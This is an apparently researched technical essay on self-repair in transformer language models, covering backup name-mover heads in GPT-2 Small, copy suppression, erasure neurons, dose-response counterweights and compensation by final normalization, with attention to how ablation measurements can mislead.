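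Expressing self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect can give huge values when the direct effect is small. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.001 and removing the head raises the logit by 0.05, self-repair is about 5,100 percent of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda tried to express one part of self-repair this way, they got percentages in the thousands, both positive and negative. They then limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which makes the average readable but also biases it. For example, three tokens with −200, 20 and 30 percent have a true average of −50 percent, but a limited average of about 17 percent.

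Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, avoid the problem by averaging before dividing. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, and measured how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John". They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed contribution was 0.5 logits in each.

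The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits and so performed slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. Pythia's developers trained all six models on the same data in the same order, so size is the most likely explanation for the difference. One task is too little evidence to extend the trend to today's much larger models, but the results don't support the idea that a large enough model can replace anything it loses.

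Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but their output is not removed entirely. In the 410-million-parameter model, they used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54.

### What direct effects leave out

All these measurements start from what a component adds directly to a logit. Rushing and Nanda regard this as a strong limitation of their work, because a component can also matter by supplying information that later components use. Suppose an early head has a direct effect of 0.02, and removing it lowers the correct logit by 1. The formula gives a self-repair of −0.98, which looks like pure breakage, even if other heads supplied some of the missing information and kept the logit from falling by 3.

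This gap is a problem when the question is about a workspace. Other processes use the contents of a workspace, so most of the contents' influence on the output should be indirect. A study of direct effects could find abundant repair near the output without showing whether anything can replace the information that those processes get from the workspace.

Early components pose a further problem because the unembedding matrix is built to interpret the final stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) examines the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction at most layers differed from the model's real average prediction by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions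 of the smallest and largest Pythia models the paper compared differ by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token.

Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to drift, in which a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failure on early layers as well established. These results concern the whole stream, whereas a direct effect concerns one component's output. The direct effect is mathematically valid at any depth because that output remains a term in the final sum. But it is a poor guide to what an early component contributes, because later layers may convert the output into something else or cancel it.

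Cancellation is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In models that do, a layer's direct effect includes content that the next layer may remove.

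Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) show in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* how misleading a head's direct effect can be. In a four-layer model, they found a first-layer head whose output later heads mostly removed. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head has a sizeable direct effect in favour of "bottom" over "top". That effect stayed much the same when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts in place of the prompt, so the head couldn't have been using the prompt to work out the answer.

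If an experimenter set this head's output to zero, most of the cancellation would disappear too, and the formula would count this as repair of a contribution that the head had never really made to the prediction. Resample ablation offers some protection because the replacement would have nearly the same direct effect as the original, so both ΔDE and the self-repair would be close to zero. But this works only if the experimenter calculates ΔDE in full. The common shortcut of assuming that ΔDE equals −DE would produce the false result again.

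Ahmad and colleagues argue that reliance on direct effects has also determined where researchers find compensation. Measuring direct effects becomes less reliable further from the output, and they say every compensating component found before their study was in a late layer. They instead intervene on a candidate component inside the already altered model, let all later layers respond, and measure how much the answer changes, which captures indirect effects too. However, they chose their candidates by the words each one's output promotes or suppresses at the unembedding, which probably brings back some of the bias toward late components.

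Researchers can also test for compensation by preventing it. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss was 0.58 logits. It grew to 0.88 when they also held the heads that had responded at their original outputs, so the responses had reduced the loss by about 0.30 logits. The other attention heads' direct effects had risen by a net of only 0.07 logits. The estimates differ partly because the responding heads also influence later components, and partly because the net figure includes heads that changed in the wrong direction.

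Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do without the unembedding as a guide to single components. They ablate a candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of other heads, and measure how much the model's whole output distribution changes each time:

score = effect of ablating the candidate after the others are gone − its effect in the intact model

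A head that compensates for the missing set should have a high score, because the model now depends on it more. The comparison is necessary because a completely dormant backup head has no effect in the intact model, so it cannot be distinguished there from a head that does nothing.

Gong and colleagues tested the score on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. The older method of measuring the change in direct effect did slightly better, at 97 percent, but the comparison favors it because researchers had originally identified these heads in much the same way. The older method also requires knowing which answer to look for, whereas the new score needs only a set of components to remove.

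## Backup: later components take over a removed job

Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 Small while studying how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

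### How the circuit finds Mary

To solve the task, a system can find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The heads do this in four steps, each at a particular place in the sentence:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. Induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because of the record from step 1. Both kinds write information about where the first "John" stands.
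3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy this information forward.
4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

The third step controls the fourth through the name movers' queries. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from its own position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the name movers' query so that it matches "John" less well. When Wang and colleagues replaced this output with the output from a sentence with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

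The name movers copy almost any name. In a test that simulated a name mover attending fully to one name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

### Removing the name movers

To check that they hadn't missed any copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The margin fell by only 5 percent. They then remeasured every head's direct effect in the damaged model and found that heads which had hardly mattered before were now the main support for "Mary". They kept the eight that had no other role in the circuit and had effects above 2 percent, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

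Of the eight backup heads, four attend and write much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Two of the eight are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers. All the heads in a GPT-2 layer read the same stream at the same time, so these two cannot respond to the loss of heads in layers 9 and 10. Their output is the same with or without those heads, so at most six of the eight can have taken over any of the removed job.

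Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment on one sentence pattern, using zero ablation, and added up what each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows for the heads don't add up to the margin because other components also contribute to it. The backups' contribution nearly tripled, but their gain of 1.11 was slightly smaller than the 1.17 gained by the remaining heads. The remaining heads include the negative name movers, which oppose "Mary" less when the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of self-repair in one setting to heads of this kind, so backup explains only part of self-repair, even in the circuit where it was named.

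The backups' response affects the answer. With the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This drop is about half of what the backups had added, perhaps because even later components responded in turn.

### Ablating twice

Backups are hard to find by removing one thing at a time. Ablating the three name movers together reduced the margin by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups together reduced it by 0.30. If the two groups worked independently, ablating both should reduce it by about 0.58, but the actual reduction was 1.30. Each group compensates when the other is removed, so the full loss appears only when both are removed.

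Comparing the loss from removing two groups together with the sum of their separate losses is a generally useful test. If either group is enough for the task, removing one reduces performance only a little and removing both reduces it a lot, so the joint loss is larger than the sum. If the task needs both groups, removing either one already ruins performance and removing the second adds little damage, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

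The conditional score that Gong and colleagues use to find backups applies the same idea to one candidate at a time. They also tested whether the backups respond specifically to losing the name movers or to any damage of that size. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and disturbance to the whole output. When they removed one of these sets instead, the score ranked a backup above another head only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

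The list of eight backup heads is probably incomplete. After the name movers and all eight backups were removed, about half the margin remained, and the model still got 71 percent of the sentences right. The eight heads that scored highest included only four of the known backups, yet holding those eight at their intact outputs lowered the margin by 0.90, more than holding the known eight did. Wang and colleagues had already run into this problem when they removed the same heads from their isolated circuit and from the full model. The two still performed alike after losing random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which their margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

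### Why a model would have backups

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the backup behavior, since a model that loses random parts during training does better if it has spares. But the Chinchilla model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 Small.

Backups are puzzling in models trained without dropout because they protect against damage that never occurs in normal use, and so seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that backups may help during training. If an update occasionally breaks a component, a model with spares loses less performance, and this "natural dropout" would favour robust networks. They also mention superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, as a possible cause, but don't explain how it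 would produce backups.

The backup name movers may look like spares only because they were studied on one kind of sentence. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but point out that parts can easily look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads might do different things across ordinary text and overlap on sentences about Mary and John. The model would then have several heads that can move names, some of which usually don't on these sentences, and there would be no spare whose existence needs explaining.

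### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda develop this idea into what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream at any depth holds a rough version of the final answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name is due. The first capable head to read that signal supplies the name, and probably also writes something that marks the job as done. If an experimenter ablates this head, the signal remains but the mark is missing, so the next capable head supplies the name without any component having to detect the damage.

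On more general text, Rushing and Nanda found cases in which the backup heads move names in an intact model. This fits the hypothesis that they are ordinary name movers that happen to be inactive on the Mary-and-John sentences.

The backups also start moving names when an experimenter replaces their input with the residual stream that the name movers read. They can therefore do the job from the same input, but something between the two sets of heads normally suppresses them. The replacement is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between, so it cannot show that the name movers' output causes the suppression.

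The third observation is that some heads write less after reading their own output. Rushing and Nanda took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the stream that feeds the same head. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further as more was added. This fits the hypothesis that the output signals that the job is done. Another possible explanation is that a head reads a normalized stream, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else the head could respond to. Other heads wrote more after the same treatment, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

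Gong and colleagues report that the backup heads already give "Mary" 0.19 of their attention on average in the intact model, compared with 0.03 for other heads. One backup gives the name 0.29 of its attention but adds only 0.07 to the margin, and its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. After the removal, the backups' outputs grow by only about 15 percent in size while their contribution nearly triples, which suggests that what they write changes more than how much they write.

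The change is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter, a half and three quarters, the backups' importance rose in almost equal steps, with no threshold at which they switched on. This is compatible with iterative inference, since a larger remaining error should get a larger correction. It also fits the argument by Ahmad and colleagues that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit are counterweights, whose response is always proportional to the signal.

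### Jobs that may have no backup

Rushing and Nanda report that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. If every layer simply worked on whatever remained to be done, these heads' jobs should have backups too. Perhaps these jobs are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, which do the same thing on every prompt. Other jobs may need several heads in a fixed order, and repeating that sequence at many depths would take up a lot of the model's capacity. Rushing and Nanda give the S-inhibition heads as an example.

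More recent results make induction heads look less like an exception. These heads let a model continue a sequence it has seen before, so researchers test them on blocks of random tokens that occur twice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of a series of models, and no model lost the ability completely. The ablation removed 63.7 percent of the gain from repetition in the most affected model, but only 4.7 percent in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2 Large.

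If induction survives the removal of some heads, that alone doesn't show backup, since a large model may have other induction heads that were already active. In four models, removing the five heads alone did matter, and the loss from removing them plus the loss from removing the rest of their group was well over the loss from removing both together. By the test above, this pattern indicates heads that work together, which supports Rushing and Nanda for those models. In the two larger GPT-2 models, the five strongest heads are nearly dispensable. Whether a job has a backup may depend as much on the model's size as on the job.

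### Backups during training

No study seems to have followed backup heads throughout training. The closest is *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which tracks the Mary-and-John task through the training of Pythia models. Early in training, the models do worse than chance. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7 percent of sentences, even though its general language prediction was improving. It had learned to copy names but not which name to avoid, so it tended to choose the repeated one.

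At that point Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of the model's 144 heads whose output at the final word made the answer worse. These heads read the name at the first "John" position, and when Dahiya and Blondin changed that name, the heads' contribution shifted to the new one. The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1 percent of its attention at this stage.

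This order of events is consistent with the idea that backups are general name copiers. Many heads can copy a name before the model has learned to direct them, so it would not be surprising if the model later had more of these heads than it needed. But Dahiya and Blondin did not check whether any of the early copiers later become backups.

Two other studies offer indirect hints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found, in a model with 14 million parameters, two heads in the same layer that both attend especially to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. Neither head can respond to the loss of the other because they are in the same layer, so this is redundancy rather than backup. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch and measured how well a linear function of the stream entering an attention layer predicts that layer's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect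 prediction, the score rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. Attention thus adds less to what the stream already contains as training continues, which should make its loss easier to compensate for, but the score doesn't measure whether any component does so.

### The signal the heads share

The name movers and their backups can do the same job. Each can supply "Mary", and each depends on information about which name occurred twice. The model still works without the name movers, so no single component that does this job is indispensable. This leaves open whether the information they all depend on is indispensable, and a workspace theorist would look for the bottleneck there.

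In this circuit the S-inhibition heads carry much of that information. Gong and colleagues found that removing them reduced the margin by 1.31, as much as removing the name movers and all eight backups together. Removing the name movers alone reduced it by 0.28.

Changing the message does more than deleting it. Wang and colleagues performed a transplant: they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those the same heads had produced on other sentences. The message turned out to have two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name. Let P be 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The margin was then roughly

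margin = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

When both parts pointed to the wrong name, the margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The name movers and backups were all still in place.

Adding an ordinary sentence to the prompt can have a similar, weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark about Mary having a good day, so that both names occurred twice, the margin fell to 1.23 and "John" scored higher than "Mary" 23 percent of the time. With the same remark about John, the margin stayed at 3.64. Spare name movers don't help when the information about which name to copy is ambiguous.

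In experiments by Gong and colleagues, removing the S-inhibition heads left about half the margin, so these heads aren't strictly necessary. Some of the information may reach the last position by another route, or later components may partly make up for its loss.

Dahiya and Blondin blocked the message nearer its source. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, they replaced the stream at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length through layers 3 to 5. The margin dropped from 3.79 to −0.34, and nothing later in the model restored it. But this effectively erases the word, and without it the sentence no longer determines who received the drink, so no system could have recovered the answer, with or without a workspace. A fairer test would leave the words intact and block everything that carries the message from the second "John" to the heads that copy "Mary".

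## Erasure: later components stop suppressing what was removed

When researchers removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers, which lower the logit of "Mary", lowered it less. This added to the effect of backup. A later component can offset a loss this way without doing anything new, because subtracting less from a logit has the same effect as adding more to it.

Rushing and Nanda explain the arithmetic with two components. The first adds x to a token's logit. The second, which takes the first's output as input, subtracts 0.7x, so together they raise the logit by only 0.3x. If an experimenter sets the first component's output to zero, the second has nothing to cancel and may subtract nothing. The logit then falls by 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x, even though no other component has replaced the first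 one's function. The cancelling is erasure, and its weakening after the removal is release, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

With x set to 1, release and backup can produce exactly the same score:

| | Release | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier component, intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Later component, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
| Support for the token, intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later component after the removal | 0 | 0.7 |
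| Support for the token after the removal | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Release leaves the model with none of its support for the token, whereas a backup preserves most of it. The loss under release is small only because the two components together never contributed much. Release is therefore not evidence that a model can manage without the removed part, and the argument against a workspace depends on cases in which other components actually compensate for the loss.

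Rushing and Nanda count a subtraction as erasure only if the later component is responding to the earlier one. A third component might instead cause the earlier one to raise a logit and the later one to lower it. Removing the earlier component would then leave the subtraction in place.

In the Hydra study, the erasers were late MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues noticed that after an ablation, the MLP contributions shrank but kept much the same pattern across layers. They describe this as negative feedback and suggest it may be a kind of memory management. They also warn that such layers could be hard to interpret, since they may respond to the model's own computations and have no clear meaning in terms of the text.

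### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* describes a single eraser in much more detail: head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because they tend to repeat words that have already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The residual stream at the last word already contains a provisional prediction, and the head attends to an earlier occurrence of the predicted token. The researchers tested this using only the weights. They gave the head a query representing one predicted token and compared how strongly it would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, it attended most to the predicted token itself.

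They ran a similar test on what the head writes. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

These two operations explain most of what the head does on ordinary web text. To show this, the researchers kept only the head's attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. The reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

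Although the head works against the model's own predictions, it improves them on average. Many of the predictions it opposes are based only on repetition. The head also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so. The researchers don't know whether either benefit explains why training produces such heads.

In the Mary-and-John sentences, copy suppression works against the right answer, "Mary". The name has already occurred and the name movers predict it strongly, so the head attends to it and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less.

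Backup heads react in the opposite way. They raise the logit of the name they attend to, but they attend to it less while the name movers are copying it. After the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit more. Both reactions make the score for "Mary" higher than it would otherwise be, so measuring the final logit cannot distinguish them.

Self-repair can also occur for negative contributions, with one suppressing head compensating for the loss of another. The second negative name mover is in layer 11, so it reads the residual stream after the first has written to it. If an experimenter ablates the first, the prediction it would have lowered reaches the second at full strength, and the second lowers it more than usual.

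Copy suppression also occurs in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. Other suppressing heads help produce the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin studied Pythia heads that lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in these sentences. Replacing one such head's output with an average cut the margin from 3.79 to 1.13 in the 160-million-parameter model, and doing the same to the corresponding head in the 1-billion-parameter model cut it from 3.23 to 1.63.

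### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for erasure in individual neurons of an MLP layer. They ablated a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M, so the last MLP layer could still respond. For each of the 2 percent of tokens on which that layer compensated most, they identified the neuron that compensated most.

Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less without the head. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would show it raising the logit more without the head, but would miss the erasure inside the layer.

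A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in LLaMA-7B and looked at the tokens on which its direct effect was largest. In over 40 percent of these cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60 percent of the neurons in a final layer barely change after an ablation, while the other 40 percent change by small amounts that largely cancel. The few largest responses can add up to more than the layer's total repair because many other neurons change in ways that counteract the repair.

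Different prompts also involve different neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair of the head was greatest. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that the same neurons often recur within one prompt. One possible reason is that each neuron suppresses its own group of related words, so the neurons that respond depend on what the model was about to predict.

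### The dose axis

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it, so it can't show what happens in between. A later component might switch on only when the signal falls below some level, or it might change steadily as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the signal in steps.

The experiment used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered "true" or "false". The measure of success was the verdict margin, the average logit of the correct answer's spellings minus the average for the wrong answer's. Each true statement was paired with a false one, and the experiment included only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

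In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement cut the verdict margin by 53 to 57 percent.

They could also move the core partway by choosing the dose λ. The dose is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when its signal is reversed.

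With the core held at a dose, they measured what a later unit contributes to the verdict. The units were mostly MLP neurons, along with some parts of attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues call each one a direction, because it writes a fixed vector scaled by a single number. They replaced that number with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell:

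E(λ) = margin before the replacement − margin after it

If E is positive, the direction was supporting the correct verdict. If it is negative, the direction was opposing it.

Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the results came close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here own is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this direction. In the full version, own has one value for true statements and another for false ones, while γ is the same for both. If γ is negative, the direction's contribution rises as the core's signal decreases, and Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight. If γ is positive, its contribution falls with the signal, and they call it a relay.

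The core could reach 81 of the directions they had selected. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 in these tests, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

One of the strongest counterweights is a neuron near the end of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, it lowers the verdict margin by 1.42 in the intact model but raises it by 0.47 when the core's signal is fully reversed.

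### How one line can look like two mechanisms

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a direction has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose λ | Contribution 0.5 − 1.5λ | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | opposes the verdict in the intact model |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | opposes it less, as in release |
| 0 | 0.5 | supports it, as if taking over |
| −1 | 2.0 | supports it strongly |

The contribution crosses zero at a dose of one third. A researcher who weakened the core to a dose of 0.5 would report weaker erasure, and one who reduced the dose to 0 would report that opposition had turned into backup. Both would be describing the same direction with the same fixed slope, and nothing in it switches on at any dose.

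Researchers can't choose the dose in an ordinary ablation. The dose is measured relative to the difference between a pair's activations, so the same replacement can be a small dose for a pair with very different activations and a very large one for a pair whose activations are nearly equal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction for single pairs.

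The effect of resample ablation depends on which statement supplies the replacement. A statement with the same truth value gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one with the opposite truth value gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. Choosing between them at random mixes these two effects, which could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw from token to token. However, they took their replacements from unrelated text, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation in that setting.

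Ahmad and colleagues qualify this in an appendix. Zero and mean ablation give the core the same activation on both statements in a pair, so it no longer distinguishes them, whatever constant is used. Their measure compares the two statements, so it then gives only the direction's own value. In the invented example, the contribution would go from −1 to 0.5 but could never reach 2. A direct effect recorded on one statement would still vary with the dose, but the same variation on its partner would cancel it in the comparison. Replacing the core's activation with a constant can therefore remove a counterweight, but it can't reverse the effect of the core's signal.

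The result of a constant ablation therefore depends largely on own, the counterweight's contribution at dose 0. In the lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted, averaged over true and false statements, 33 of the 52 counterweights still oppose the verdict at that dose, two of them only just, which is release. Eight others have changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it, as in the invented example, but all eight are in Llama and have very shallow slopes. The remaining 11 support the verdict even in the intact model and support it more when the core's signal is gone, which is closer to the Hydra effect. Among these directions, release is much more common than a change of sign.

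### The same test on Mary and John

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the relevant heads. They took two name movers in layer 9 as the core and used pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so they could respond.

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The study lists five of them as backups. The copy-suppressing head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded.

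The last head was the negative name mover in layer 11, whose response fell and then rose. It reads the core's signal largely through the copy-suppressing head in layer 10, which was also changing with the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the layer 10 head together with the core, so that it could no longer absorb most of the change, the layer 11 head's response became nearly linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27.

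### Does self-repair have a single explanation?

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation because it is so noisy. Ahmad and colleagues reply that it does have one, a coupling that exists before any ablation. In their view, what looks like a reaction to damage is a fixed coefficient acting on a changed input.

There is good evidence that the directions Ahmad and colleagues tested have such couplings. The model's weights alone predict fairly well which slopes will be steep. They measured how closely the vector written by the core aligns with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the alignment doesn't indicate whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it tracks a direction's effect in the intact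 model about as well as it tracks the slope. They also found that the same directions compensated in versions of the models from before instruction training, so instruction training can't be the source of the compensation.

But the 68 of 81 directions that "follow the law" only needed a slope reliably different from zero, even if their responses were not very straight. The doses of 0.5 and −0.5 also lie between those used for the fit, so almost any smooth curve should predict the responses there fairly well. A curve with one extra term had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the held-out measurements. The curvature is small, and the line is a useful approximation, but these results don't show that a straight line fits better than other smooth curves.

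Two components can also have similar lines for different reasons. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to certain later heads but left it in place for the rest of the model. Copy-suppressing heads then subtracted less. Backup heads, which had contributed more after a full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. Backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, while copy suppression depends on the signal the retrieval heads write.

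*Copy Suppression* supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 Small, most backup heads changed little when the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", so something else in that output must be controlling them. All this is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' law, because a signal can reach a counterweight by any route and still have a proportional effect. But then the law describes how much a component responds without explaining how. In this sense, release and backup remain two mechanisms, even if one equation fits both. Normalization is another exception, since it can offset a loss when no later component is left to respond.

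Another limitation is that picking directions by words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong" may well favour ones that act on the verdict directly. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. The study also doesn't show how much of a model's total compensation comes from counterweights. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, a large share of the neurons in a layer shifted slightly, and a search for recognisable vocabulary might miss most of them.

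The four larger models did only one task, and the measurements came from one position, just before the answer. The GPT-2 test adds a second task, but it also ends in a choice between two words. When a model writes a paragraph, there may be no single pair of alternatives to define a dose.

Beyond full reversal, pushing the core further has less and less effect, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations often go that far. Mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40 percent of pairs for one of the two name movers in the GPT-2 core, and in 8 percent for the other. In those cases the law applies in principle but doesn't predict the result.

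The claim would fail outright for a component that has no coupling to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their study doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Gong and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 Small except the name movers by how much damage ablating each one alone did, and the eight known backup heads came near the bottom. That ranking doesn't show that the backups are gated, because a head can have no net effect and still be coupled to the signal. With own = 1 and γ = −1, its contribution is exactly 0 in the intact model and rises as soon as the signal weakens. A gate can be found by weakening the signal slightly and checking whether the component stays inactive. In the GPT-2 test, the five backups that followed the law were already close to their lines at a dose of 0.5, so they don't seem to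 have a threshold.

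## Normalization, and how much each mechanism restores

Release and backup both need a later component that changes its output. The final normalization can offset part of an ablation's effect even when there is no later component, because it divides by S, which is proportional to the length of the last residual vector. If the ablation shortens that vector, S shrinks and the other components' contributions are scaled up.

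### Why the remaining contributions grow

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a last-layer head in a model with parallel attention and MLP layers, where only the normalization can respond. Let u be the token's row of the unembedding matrix. In the intact model,

logit = (final stream · u) / S

Ablating the head changes the final stream by some vector Δh and changes the divisor to S′:

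new logit = (final stream · u + Δh · u) / S′

The change in direct effect uses the old divisor, so ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S. The new logit is therefore (S/S′) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE, and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the token's logit is 12, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so normalization has repaired 0.23.

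Subtracting ΔDE from both sides puts the repair in a simpler form:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

In the example, this is 2 percent of the 11.5 logits that remain. For a given ratio, the repair depends on how much support the token still has, regardless of what the head was doing. The same factor multiplies every other token's logit, so rescaling can't change which token ranks first, apart from the effect of any fixed offsets the model adds after dividing. If removing a head puts "John" ahead of "Mary", normalization widens John's lead. This kind of repair raises a score without restoring any information, so it doesn't support the argument against a workspace.

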